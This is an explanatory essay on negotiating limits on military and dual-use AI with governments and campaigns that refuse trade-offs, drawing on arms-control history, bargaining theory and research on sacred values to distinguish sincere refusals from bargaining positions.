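# Negotiating verifiable limits on military and dual-use AI with parties that refuse trade-offs

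## What AI arms control tries to limit, and the vocabulary of bargaining

Arms control limits weapons by agreement among states that might otherwise use them on one another. Diplomats have spent more than a decade trying to extend it to artificial intelligence (AI), and some governments have refused. In November 2026 about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Delegates in Geneva agreed only to keep working towards a possible text until 2028.

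Besides those three, the arms developers that preferred an agreement without legal force included Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. The refusals also differed in what they covered. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that in early October Washington had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, so the Americans were willing to discuss autonomous weapons but not to take on a legal duty. Judging what a government is turning down requires knowing what kinds of limit there are and what the government gets without an agreement.

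### Possession, production, deployment and use

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), a study of why past agreements held or failed, uses "arms control" to mean any agreement between states to control a weapon, at any stage from initial research to battlefield use. This includes tacit understandings, such as the restraint the United States and the Soviet Union showed over anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War.

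Two of the standard examples concern poison gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a limit on use, under which members promised not to fight with gas or bacteriological weapons but could still develop, produce and stockpile both, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added the limit on production. Under its first article, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, members undertake never to develop, produce, keep or use chemical weapons, and to destroy the ones they own. The usual example of a limit on deployment is the Outer Space Treaty. The Arms Control Association explains in *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* that members may own nuclear weapons and even fire ballistic missiles through space, but may not station nuclear weapons there.

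New START, the last treaty on the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, limited possession as well as deployment. Each side could deploy 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers, and possess 800 launchers in total, including those out of service, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The limit on idle launchers guarded against breakout, meaning a rapid or secret move past an agreed limit before the others can respond. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The next day, a senior American official told the Conference on Disarmament that the United States still had undeployed nuclear capacity that it could bring into use (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

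Capability limits, such as the ceiling of 800 launchers, restrict what a party may build or possess. Use limits, such as the Geneva Protocol, restrict what it may do with what it possesses. A government gives up less under a use limit because it keeps the weapon and the option to use it, but this also makes the limit less reassuring to its rivals. Before ratifying the Geneva Protocol, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each declared that it would cease to bind if any one country broke it. Such a reservation matters mainly to a state that expects to keep a stock of gas.

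### Why AI fits badly

Most of these treaties cover objects that can be defined and counted, but Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology with countless applications, most of them unrelated to war. A treaty banning AI would be like a nineteenth-century treaty banning industrialization, because no one could say where the banned thing began. The comparison leaves some room for hope, though, since states of that period did write rules for particular industrial products, including submarines, exploding bullets and gas shells. The rules that failed seldom did so because they lacked a definition. The submarine rules, for example, required crews to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed them to fire from even lightly armed ships.

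AI is also dual-use, meaning the same technology serves civilian and military ends. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) takes this contrast from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison and adds that AI also develops faster, so the state of the art may have advanced before a years-long negotiation ends. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to argue that restraint is harder when outsiders cannot easily distinguish military from civilian applications, and harder still when the technology is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. AI has both features. A government that gives up a large general-purpose model because it could help with cyberattacks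 also gives up the model's other uses.

Trained models are also easier to copy than warheads, because copying a model's files comes close to producing a second model, while a country that has read a warhead's design still has to build the warhead. In 2023 LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant to share selectively, leaked onto the message board 4chan. Other developers had released open equivalents of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, 14 months after the original. Military AI can also be hard to detect. From outside, a missile that picks its own target may look just like one that cannot, and its owner can switch it from one to the other with a software update.

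The hardware is easier to see. Developers train the most capable models, usually called frontier models, on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks in large data centres. Engineers call this processing compute and measure it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Between 2010 and 2022, the compute used to train the leading models grew ten-billionfold. Chips are physical goods, and in 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90 percent of the market for the machines that make them. Chip controls can work despite some smuggling, because a buyer needs a great many chips to gain much capability. The American export controls of October 2022 relied on this logic to restrict China's access, meaning its use of a capability that someone else makes or controls.

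Lamberth and Scharre describe two weaknesses of controlling AI by limiting compute. Running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so limiting chips does little to control a model that has already spread. Developers also keep finding ways to do the same work with less compute. In image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2021. A FLOP threshold that covers every dangerous model one year will miss some a few years later unless the parties keep lowering it.

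### The limits now proposed

The narrowest proposal concerns nuclear launch. In April 2026 more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies met in California at a conference that Shaw and colleagues describe. The organisers afterwards issued seven principles, one of which is that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. This is a use limit. A state could comply fully and still let AI sift the warnings on which its leaders decide, which is one of Shaw and colleagues' concerns. A rival probably couldn't observe whether the state was complying. Even this modest idea has had a poor reception in formal diplomacy. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft final document, and still failed to agree on it.

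Proposals on autonomous weapons mix the two kinds of limit. According to Excélsior, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, wants states to prohibit two categories: weapons whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, and weapons designed or used to attack human beings directly. The second prohibition therefore covers both design and use. A remotely piloted drone can fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Anews also points out that not every autonomous weapon relies on AI, since a sensor and a fixed description of the target may be enough.

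A cap on training compute is a capability limit that would forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP, and it would restrict companies more than armies. Lamberth and Scharre stopped short of a cap, but wanted American developers to report large training runs to regulators and protect the resulting models from theft. A pause in frontier development is more drastic than a cap because developers would temporarily stop training models stronger than existing ones. A party that accepts a pause gives up civilian as well as military gains, and one that believes it is behind may suspect that the pause is meant to keep it there.

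Fujimoto and Benz also count Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as arms control. Under this scheme, rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. This is closer to deterrence than to agreement, but a state that turns down a pause might have to reckon with such sabotage. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time for AI arms control has come, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They point instead to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or a notification, that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any capability. Lamberth and Scharre suggested an agreement on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972.

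### When limits have held

Lamberth and Scharre searched the historical record for what would make proposals like these last, first in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and then in the 2023 article. Their work predates the current proposals, but their two conditions remain a useful starting point. The parties must find a limit desirable, and it must be feasible.

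The desirability of arms control depends on how a weapon's military value compares with what Lamberth and Scharre call its perceived horribleness, which covers needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting a political or military balance. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones in nearly every respect, but states have kept them because no other weapon does what they do, while most states have given up gas. States sometimes give up useful weapons too. Gas forces enemy soldiers into masks, in which they see less and shoot worse, yet armies have mostly forgone that advantage, largely because they feared retaliation in kind. In James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which Lamberth and Scharre cite, a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other.

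To be feasible, a limit must draw a clear line. Before the First World War, states had outlawed gas released from projectiles, but at Ypres the German army released chlorine from canisters. The parties must also be able to keep to the limit when accidents happen. In August 1940, German bombers that had flown off course hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the mutual restraint on bombing cities collapsed. Each party also needs a way to find out whether the others comply, and an agreement has a better chance if it requires the consent of fewer parties.

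Legal form, however, seems to have made little difference. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and have kept to informal arrangements such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts missile exports. If Lamberth and Scharre are right, the argument in Geneva over a binding text was about something other than whether the rules would work, perhaps the precedent or which states get to impose rules on others.

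Their scheme does not distinguish between reasons for refusing arms control. Value and horribleness are both perceptions, and neither work offers a way to measure them before a state has signed or declined. Any refusal is therefore classed as low desirability, whether a defence ministry finds the weapon very useful or a government considers it non-negotiable. Bargaining theory has more precise terms for this difference.

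### Best alternative and zone of agreement

Arms control is based on the assumption that enemies can both gain from a deal. Fujimoto and Benz trace the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who treated war as a game in which one side's loss need not equal the other side's gain.

Country A is building a fleet of autonomous drones that is worth $3 billion to it, because the same security would cost that much in another form. Its neighbour, country B, would have to spend $5 billion on defences against the drones. If they reach no agreement, A keeps its fleet and B pays for its defences. The outcome a party gets without a deal is its best alternative, which negotiation texts call its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). It determines the worst deal the party will accept. A will scrap the fleet for anything worth more than $3 billion, and B will pay up to $5 billion to have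 it scrapped. The zone of agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to its best alternative, therefore runs from $3 billion to $5 billion. At a price of $4 billion, each country is $1 billion better off than without a deal.

Now suppose B's engineers invent a jammer that stops the drones for $2 billion. B will no longer pay more than $2 billion and A will still take no less than $3 billion, so the zone is empty. A will reject every offer B is willing to make, because B's alternative has improved while A values its drones exactly as before. Someone who saw only the rejections might wrongly conclude that A had grown devoted to its drones.

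The standard advice in such a case is to add a second issue that the two sides value differently. Suppose B can license advanced chips to A, which would cost B $0.5 billion and be worth $2 billion to A. A then needs only $1 billion in cash to reach its minimum of $3 billion, and B can pay up to $1.5 billion in cash before it reaches its maximum of $2 billion. With the licence included, any cash payment between $1 billion and $1.5 billion leaves both sides better off, whereas no payment of cash alone would have done so.

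The arithmetic works because A can put a figure on its fleet. In the usual model a party scores a package by adding up the issues, each multiplied by a weight:

*V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …*

Here *x₁* is how well the party does on the first issue and *w₁* is how much it cares about that issue, and likewise for the other issues. A loss of one unit on the first issue takes *w₁/w₂* units of the second to offset. This ratio may be enormous, but it is finite, so a patient negotiator with enough to offer can in principle compensate for the loss.

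Suppose instead that A will not give up the fleet for any sum. It ranks packages the way a dictionary orders words, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones match. A first considers whether it keeps the drones, and compares chips and cash only between packages that are equal in that respect. If B can keep raising its offer, no finite weight on the drones reproduces this ranking. Adding more issues to the negotiation does not make A any more likely to agree to scrap the fleet.

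Parties on either side of a weapons negotiation can refuse trade-offs. A government may refuse to trade away a capability, and a campaign may refuse to accept anything short of a ban. The ICRC's statement after the Geneva conference, quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, asks states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are "never handed over to machines". The word "never" gives no terms on which an exception would be acceptable. A negotiator who hears it has to find out whether the speaker would accept a trade but isn't saying so, or would accept none, and in that case what is left to negotiate.

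## What it means to refuse a trade-off

Psychologists use a multiple-choice question to identify people who would refuse any trade. It comes from *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997), a study of values that resist trade-offs, particularly against money. One version, reproduced in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin), is about causing the extinction of a fish species. Respondents can answer that they do not object, that it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or that it is "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits". Anyone who picks the last answer holds what Baron and Spranca call a protected value, more commonly known as a sacred value. This is a value its holder says must not be given up however great the benefit.

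Such answers are easy to obtain. Lim and Baron asked students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States a similar question about 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. In 54.5 percent of answers, the student said the action should not be allowed under any circumstances. Lim and Baron chose the actions after a pilot study, so the figure doesn't show how common sacred values are in general.

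Baron and Spranca explain these values as rules about what a person may do, and only indirectly about how the world turns out. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) give the example of people with a sacred value for forests, who say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect the share price or anyone else's behaviour. Such people also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. On this account, a government with a sacred value might refuse to sign away a weapon that it would be prepared to lose in battle.

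### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite significance, so that its members may not weigh it against ordinary goods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues argue that the comparison itself is harmful, or in their words, "to compare is to destroy". Someone who works out the cash value of a friendship has already damaged the friendship, whatever the answer.

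A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for money or another ordinary good, while a tragic trade-off exchanges one sacred value for another. Tetlock and colleagues tested the difference on 228 people, who read about a hospital director facing a decision. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had only one liver for two dying boys. Some participants read that he decided quickly, others that he decided after long thought.

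Participants were more outraged at Robert when he thought for a long time before choosing Johnny over the money than when he chose quickly, although the boy lived in both cases. On a seven-point scale, their outrage averaged 3.43 after long thought and 1.51 after a quick decision. The pattern reversed for the tragic choice between two lives, where outrage averaged 3.18 after long thought and 4.37 after a quick decision.

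Communities differ in which trade-offs they consider taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about buying and selling votes, body organs, adoption rights and substitutes for military service. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians hardly minded. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) also reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

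### An absolute ranking and a very high price

The dictionary-style ranking of country A, which would not scrap its drones for any sum, is what economists call a lexicographic preference. To write it down, describe each package by two numbers. Let *s* be 1 if the party keeps the protected thing and 0 if it gives it up, and let *m* be the value of everything else in the package, in billions of dollars. The party prefers (*s*, *m*) to (*s′*, *m′*) if

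*s > s′*, or *s = s′* and *m > m′*.

Poliquin, in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, makes the same point using indifference curves, the lines economists draw through packages that a person likes equally. Economists cannot draw such a line for a protected good.

Suppose one government prices its drone fleet at $500 billion and scores packages as 500*s* + *m*, while another uses the lexicographic ranking. Both would turn down offers of $10 billion and $400 billion. Only an offer above $500 billion, which nobody is going to make, would distinguish them.

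When the risk of losing the fleet is small, the two governments respond differently to much smaller offers. Suppose an agreement lets each government keep its fleet but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it. The first government will sign for anything over $0.5 billion ($500 billion × 0.001). The second, if it ranks packages by the probability of keeping the fleet, will not sign for any sum. Hardly anyone is that strict. Baron and Leshner found that people gave fewer absolute answers when the violation was smaller or less probable. The lexicographic ranking is therefore best treated as a limiting case that real refusals approximate over some range of offers.

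It also matters that *s* takes only two values. If *s* counted drones, the government would give up its whole treasury for one more drone. It is more plausible that a government would protect a rule this way, since it either keeps the rule or breaks it. This also fits the finding that people who hold sacred values seem not to care about quantity.

That finding depends on how the question is put. Bartels and Medin told 74 students that a dam threatened 20 species of fish, and that opening it would save them but kill some species downstream. When asked to name the largest downstream loss they would accept, students with a sacred value for species gave lower numbers than the rest, as if any loss were too much. But when asked for a yes or no at 2 species lost, then 6, then 10 and so on, they tolerated higher losses than the others, as one would expect of people who wanted to save as many species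 as possible. The second format seems to imply that some trade is proper. Bartels and Medin borrow an analogy from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which someone may be unwilling to sell an heirloom at any price but, having decided to sell, may feel that respect for it requires getting the best price available. Someone who refuses a trade-off when asked one way may therefore accept it when asked another way.

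### Why rivals who could settle do not

Political scientists came to refusal by studying war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war destroys things they could have divided beforehand. Suppose two rivals, A and B, dispute something worth 1 to each of them. A would win a conflict with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 from fighting, whoever won. A then expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If they can divide the thing, any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting. This zone of agreement exists as long as fighting causes losses.

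Fearon saw three reasons why rational rivals could still miss a deal they both prefer to war. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. One side may expect the other to break the deal later. Or the issue in dispute may be indivisible. Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing reason, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or take turns. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, nobody proposed that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne should reign in alternate years. Fearon attributes this to conventions that made the idea unworkable at home, rather than to anything inherently indivisible about a throne.

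Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility cannot explain war on its own. Suppose A and B both want exclusive control of a powerful AI model, which only one of them can have. Control is worth 1 to each side. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, but each loses 0.1 from the fighting itself, so the expected value of fighting is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. If they draw lots with the same odds instead, their expected values rise to 0.6 and 0.4 because they avoid those losses.

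Whichever side loses the draw does better by going back on the deal. The loser gets nothing under the deal, but by fighting, A can still expect 0.5 and B can still expect 0.3. Both sides know this beforehand. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which is cheaper than a lawsuit but pointless if the loser can go to court anyway. The obstacle is therefore a commitment problem, because the sides can find a bargain but cannot bind themselves to it.

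A party with a sacred value would accept the draw if an outside power could enforce the result and the party ranked outcomes purely lexicographically. A's chance of getting the model is 0.6 whether it fights or draws lots, so the two options tie on the protected attribute. A then prefers the draw because it avoids the losses from fighting.

A may still refuse the draw if its value is a rule about its own conduct, as Baron and Spranca suppose. By entering, A agrees to a 0.4 probability of having to hand over the model, whereas losing it in a fight requires no agreement. The shareholder who will not profit from felled forests, even when refusing saves no trees, reasons the same way. On Tetlock's account, A could also object that staking the model already treats it as something one can lose on fair terms. Raising A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7 weakens neither objection. The sacred value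 is therefore a separate obstacle from the one Powell describes, because it can block even a perfectly enforceable deal.

### Other reasons for a flat no

A party may demand "all or nothing" because the object in dispute cannot be divided or because it holds a value sacred, but if indivisibility is the only obstacle, it will accept a side payment or an enforceable lottery. Parties that hold nothing sacred can refuse just as flatly in several other situations.

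A commitment problem can do so even when nobody is fighting over an object. Powell's model of shifting power fits a state that leads in military AI and turns down a pause in development. Suppose its rival would win a confrontation today with probability 0.4, and a confrontation would destroy a fifth of whatever is at stake. By forcing the issue now the leader can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original stake. If the rival used the pause to raise its chances to 0.7, it could afterwards insist on 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which would leave the leader 0.44. The leader refuses. Had the rival's chances risen only to 0.6, it could have insisted on no more than 0.48, and the leader, left with 0.52, would have done better to accept. In general, when both sides care enough about the future, peaceful bargaining breaks down if

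*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where *Δ* is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that fighting destroys. With *d* at 0.2, the threshold is a rise of 0.25. The rival may promise to be content with less, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it had caught up. What would change the leader's answer is a guarantee, or a slower shift.

Some governments refuse because they judge that survival is at stake. A small country may believe that its autonomous drones are all that keeps a much larger neighbour from invading. A cash payment would then be worthless, because the country might not survive to spend it. The government ranks survival first and values the drones only as a means to it, so a reliable alliance or the neighbour's disarmament could make them negotiable. Such judgements can also harden as the facts become clearer. Powell recalls that Britain grew surer during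 1939 that it was unwilling to satisfy Hitler, so better information made agreement less likely. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

A negotiator may also deliberately give up the ability to concede. Thomas Schelling's example is a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than a certain price. He would lose the bet if he paid more, so a seller who knows about it must accept his price or lose the sale. In AI diplomacy, a minister might announce before the talks that she will resign if her country accepts a cap on training compute. Her refusal is then real, though she may have had no objection to a cap the week before. It lasts only as long as the promise binds her, and giving the cap another name might be enough to release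 her.

Some refusals come from people outside the negotiations. An American president who wanted a treaty capping training compute would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 out of 100 could block it. If that many objected to the terms, the president's negotiators would have to refuse them, even if they and the president liked them. A concession aimed at the president would achieve nothing, but one that mattered to a few of those senators might help.

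These causes can combine, and parties seldom say which ones apply. A government with a commitment problem may prefer to talk about sovereignty or honour, because it would be rude to admit that it fears being cheated and unwise to admit that it fears falling behind. Baron and Leshner remark that negotiators often falsely claim sacred values as a ploy. Some issues are also pseudo-sacred, meaning that the holder calls them non-negotiable but trades them when the alternative to a deal is bad enough. Misjudging the cause can harm the negotiation. Offering more is the natural response to a party that demands a lot, but it does nothing to solve a commitment problem. Where the value is sacred, it can set off the backfire effect, in which adding a reward or a threat to a deal reduces support for it.

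### From refusing a trade to refusing every agreement

When a party does hold a sacred value, observers often conclude that talks are hopeless. For a government and its autonomous drones, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The government treats keeping its drones as a sacred value.
2. A party with a sacred value will not exchange it for any benefit.
3. Any agreement about the drones would require the government to exchange them for some benefit.
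4. So the government will accept no agreement about the drones.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first two may well be true, but it is false that every agreement about the drones would require giving them up. Suppose the neighbours propose that each side announce its drone flights near the border, and the government expects this to save it $1 billion in accidents and false alarms. The government gets *s* = 1 and *m* = 1 with the deal, and *s* = 1 and *m* = 0 without it, so it accepts. Among packages that leave the drones alone, a lexicographic party bargains like any other. It can negotiate over money, timing, chips and the wording of the preamble, and it may concede a lot on these because none of them affects what it protects.

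The refusal to exchange is also narrower than it sounds. In one experiment, Baron and Leshner asked people to think of a benefit that would justify an act they might have called unacceptable whatever the benefit. In 51 cases the person had called the act unacceptable in this absolute way, and in about two-thirds of those they could think of a benefit that would justify it. The most common kind, in 20 cases, was more of the same thing, such as losing some species to save a larger number. Baron and Leshner warn that earlier questions about such exchanges may have suggested this answer. In another experiment, people imagined being president and having to choose between cuts to two programmes, both of which they had said they would protect. In 66 percent of cases they did not think it immoral to sacrifice either one for the other. The participants were mostly students answering questionnaires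 about decisions they would never have to make, so we can infer little about defence ministries from the percentages. But the answers suggest that "not for any benefit" often means "not for a benefit of a lower kind", which leaves tragic trade-offs open.

Sacred values can require action as well as forbid it. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values*, found that in environmental dilemmas people with such values were more likely to feel obliged to act than forbidden to. A government may therefore feel bound to possess a weapon while a campaign feels bound to abolish it. If each ranks possession above every other issue, the pessimists are right that no package on possession is acceptable to both. The two sides can still agree on other issues, provided neither regards the lesser agreement as a betrayal.

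### Whose value it is

Every experiment described above measured individuals, not states. Fearon models each state as a single rational actor, though he considers it very important in practice that leaders can enjoy the gains of a war while others suffer the losses. Powell describes a case in which two states fight because factions inside one of them cannot commit to sharing power at home. The two states would not fight if each were a single actor.

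Lim and Baron found that the share of absolute answers differed widely among students but not significantly among the three countries. Nine students gave no absolute answers and three gave only absolute answers. Among the Americans, women gave absolute answers 68 percent of the time and men 42 percent. On questions such as censorship of art and university admission by race, the national differences mostly followed government policy, so policy may shape values as well as be shaped by them.

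When a state refuses a trade-off over military AI, the people behind the refusal may want different things. A head of government may want to stay in office. An air force may believe its future and budget depend on autonomous aircraft. A company may refuse on principle to let its model choose targets, even though its investors would happily sell the service. Members of the public may hold the most absolute views, since holding them demands little of them. Baron argues in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* that goals people try to impose on others can become prominent in voting because a vote has so little effect on the voter's own interests. Describing the refusal as the state's sacred value obscures these differences and which people would have to change their minds.

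It also makes the value look older and more fixed than it may be. Powell cites Stacie Goddard's argument that leaders make territory seem indivisible by the way they justify their claims while bargaining, and Ron Hassner's that it comes to seem indivisible as a dispute drags on. If the same is true of technology, a leader who calls an AI programme the nation's destiny to win more concessions in return for limiting it may find a few years later that the public believed the claim and won't accept any limits.

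The hospital experiment suggests how such a public would treat its negotiators. Robert lost standing for thinking hard about the money, even when he went on to save the child. An official whose voters consider a weapon sacred runs the same risk by asking for time to study an offer. The official is safer refusing at once and in public, even if they privately think the offer is good.

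## How to tell a sincere refusal from a bargaining position

A government that calls a weapon "not negotiable" may mean one of three things, according to *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009). It may be stating a true constraint, in which case it will sign nothing that gives up the weapon. It may be using the phrase as a tactic to get better terms for a weapon it is willing to give up. Or the issue may be pseudo-sacred, meaning the government holds the value sincerely but will trade it under pressure. A negotiator who mistakes a tactic for a constraint drops an issue the government would have traded, while one who makes the opposite mistake keeps improving an offer the government will never accept.

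A party that gives way may still have been sincere when it refused. When Baron and Leshner had people search for benefits that would justify an act, the share of answers that ruled the act out absolutely fell from 48 to 34 percent. It barely changed for acts that the same people did not have to reconsider. In another experiment, people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Some said they would accept no risk of a particular harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. When the benefit was certain, these people still approved the wheat in 43 percent of cases if the chance of harm was one in 10 million, and in 7.5 percent if it was one in ten. Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held". They think some demands in negotiations are also honest at first but yield to questioning.

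### The loggers and the tribe

Tenbrunsel and colleagues tested whether principles block agreement even when the alternative to a deal is bad. They gave 212 graduate business students a role-play about a logging company that had bought the right to fell four groves of sugar pines on land that a Native American tribe held sacred. Students with more pro-environment views played the tribe. The students negotiated in pairs over how many groves the company would fell, whether it would clear-cut them or take only the most valuable trees, and how many schools it would pay for.

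Before meeting, every student wrote a short essay. Some described the principles at stake as passionately as they could, while the control group only outlined how they would approach the negotiation. The researchers also varied the strength of the students' best alternative to a deal, which was going to court. Students with a strong alternative read that their side had a 25 percent chance of losing in court, and those with a weak one read that the chance was 75 percent. Both students in a pair had the same kind of alternative.

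With strong alternatives to a deal, 21 percent of the principle-focused pairs reached an impasse, compared with 4 percent of the controls. With weak alternatives, the figures were 0 and 8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Principle-focused students with strong alternatives also liked their opponents less and found them less credible. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that people stand on principle when they have strong alternatives, and that the issues they call sacred are often better described as "pseudo-sacred."

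The evidence for this is thin. The group sizes imply that about five of 24 principle-focused pairs deadlocked when alternatives were strong, compared with one of 28 control pairs, so the main result depends on a difference of four pairs. The other 19 principle-focused pairs reached a deal. Tenbrunsel and colleagues acknowledge that the students, who were taking a negotiation class, may have felt they were supposed to settle.

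The students also did not arrive with the tribe's values, and their scoring sheet had already given the land a point value. The tribe lost 800 points for each clear-cut grove and gained 400 for each school, so two schools offset one grove. If the company felled all four groves selectively and built four schools, the tribe would score −320. Even with a strong alternative, it could expect only −1,000 from court. A student who followed the sheet therefore had good reason to exchange sacred land for schools, and an essay could have only a limited effect on that.

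A concession made under pressure also doesn't prove that a party would trade the value for something else. Suppose a member of the tribe cares only about the trees, not about schools or legal fees. If the tribe has a 25 percent chance of losing all four groves in court, it would lose one on average, so this person would reject a deal that sacrificed two. If the chance is 75 percent, the average loss is three groves, and the same person would accept the deal. In both cases, the person weighs trees only against other trees. Tenbrunsel and colleagues recognise that a bad alternative can threaten the value more than a concession does, but they call this behaviour "pseudo-sacred" too.

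### Whether every refusal has a price

Some policymakers argue that all sacred values are pseudo-sacred, because nobody can devote unlimited time and money to any one thing. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, answer with the case of the Lakota Sioux, who have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills despite their poverty. The Sioux say their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people. An economist could reply that they are holding out for something they value more than the money. Atran and Axelrod object that one can give this explanation for any refusal after the event, and that it predicts nothing.

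This is a good objection to the sweeping claim, but it does not defeat the narrower one. Tenbrunsel and colleagues predicted that principles would cause deadlock only when the alternatives to a deal were strong, and their results could have contradicted this. Atran and Axelrod predict that adding money to an offer can make it less acceptable. In 2005 they asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation society should give a bomber's family. Support fell as the sum rose from 10,000 dinars to 100,000, and fell much further at one million. Interviews suggested that people saw a small payment as help for a household that had lost a wage earner and perhaps its home, while a large one made the bomber seem to have acted for money. If they had merely been holding out for more, support would have risen with the sum.

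Atran and Axelrod also accept that politicians exploit sacred values for votes and prestige. A negotiator therefore needs tests to tell sincere refusals from bargaining positions, and can find them by considering how each kind of party would respond to a change in its situation.

### Four tests

| Test | True constraint | Tactic | Pseudo-sacred issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alternative to a deal gets worse | Still refuses | Concedes | Concedes once it is bad enough |
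| Refusing has a real cost | Pays it | Pays little | Pays up to a point |
| The talks move to private | Same position | Softer position | Same position |
| The other side offers more | Anger | Counter-offer | Anger while the alternative is good |

Making a party's alternative to a deal worse distinguishes a true constraint from the other two, but only if the added harm falls on something other than what the party is protecting. In the earlier example, the tribe has a 25 percent chance of losing in court. If the company offers to clear-cut two groves and build no schools, the deal scores −1,600 and court scores −1,000, including 200 points for legal fees. If the fees rise to 1,000 points, court scores −1,800 and a tribe that follows the sheet will settle. A tribe that counts only trees will still go to court, where it expects to lose one grove instead of two. Similarly, trade sanctions make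 it more expensive for a government to keep its autonomous drones, whereas an enemy's plan to bomb the drone factories threatens the drones themselves. A government that accepts a partial limit because of the bombing plan may be saving as many drones as it can.

Because bluffing is easy, a government that has turned down aid or lost an ally over its drones has given better evidence of sincerity than one that has only made speeches about them. But a party holding out for a better offer also rejects the early ones, and a government that expects many more negotiations may accept a loss in this one to gain a reputation for firmness. Sacrifice is also weaker evidence when the leaders who decide don't bear it, as when sanctions hurt the population instead. The test can also miss sincere values. Baron and Leshner point out that people who sincerely want to protect endangered species buy products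 that harm them, and may feel guilty about it, so inconsistent behaviour is weak evidence that a value is insincere.

Private positions matter because people may defend a norm in public only to avoid disapproval. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, measured this with list experiments, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Some receive a list with a sensitive statement added, and the difference between the groups' average counts shows how many people agree with it. Between 10 and 17 percent of Americans misstated their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. Blair and colleagues note that direct questions cannot distinguish these people from sincere opponents.

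The method estimates a share of a population, so it can't show whether a single minister's refusal is sincere. For that, a negotiator has to rely on back channels, where an envoy may hint at concessions without the authority to make them, or may keep bluffing. A minister who is privately willing to compromise may also be unable to do so if voters or generals would punish a concession.

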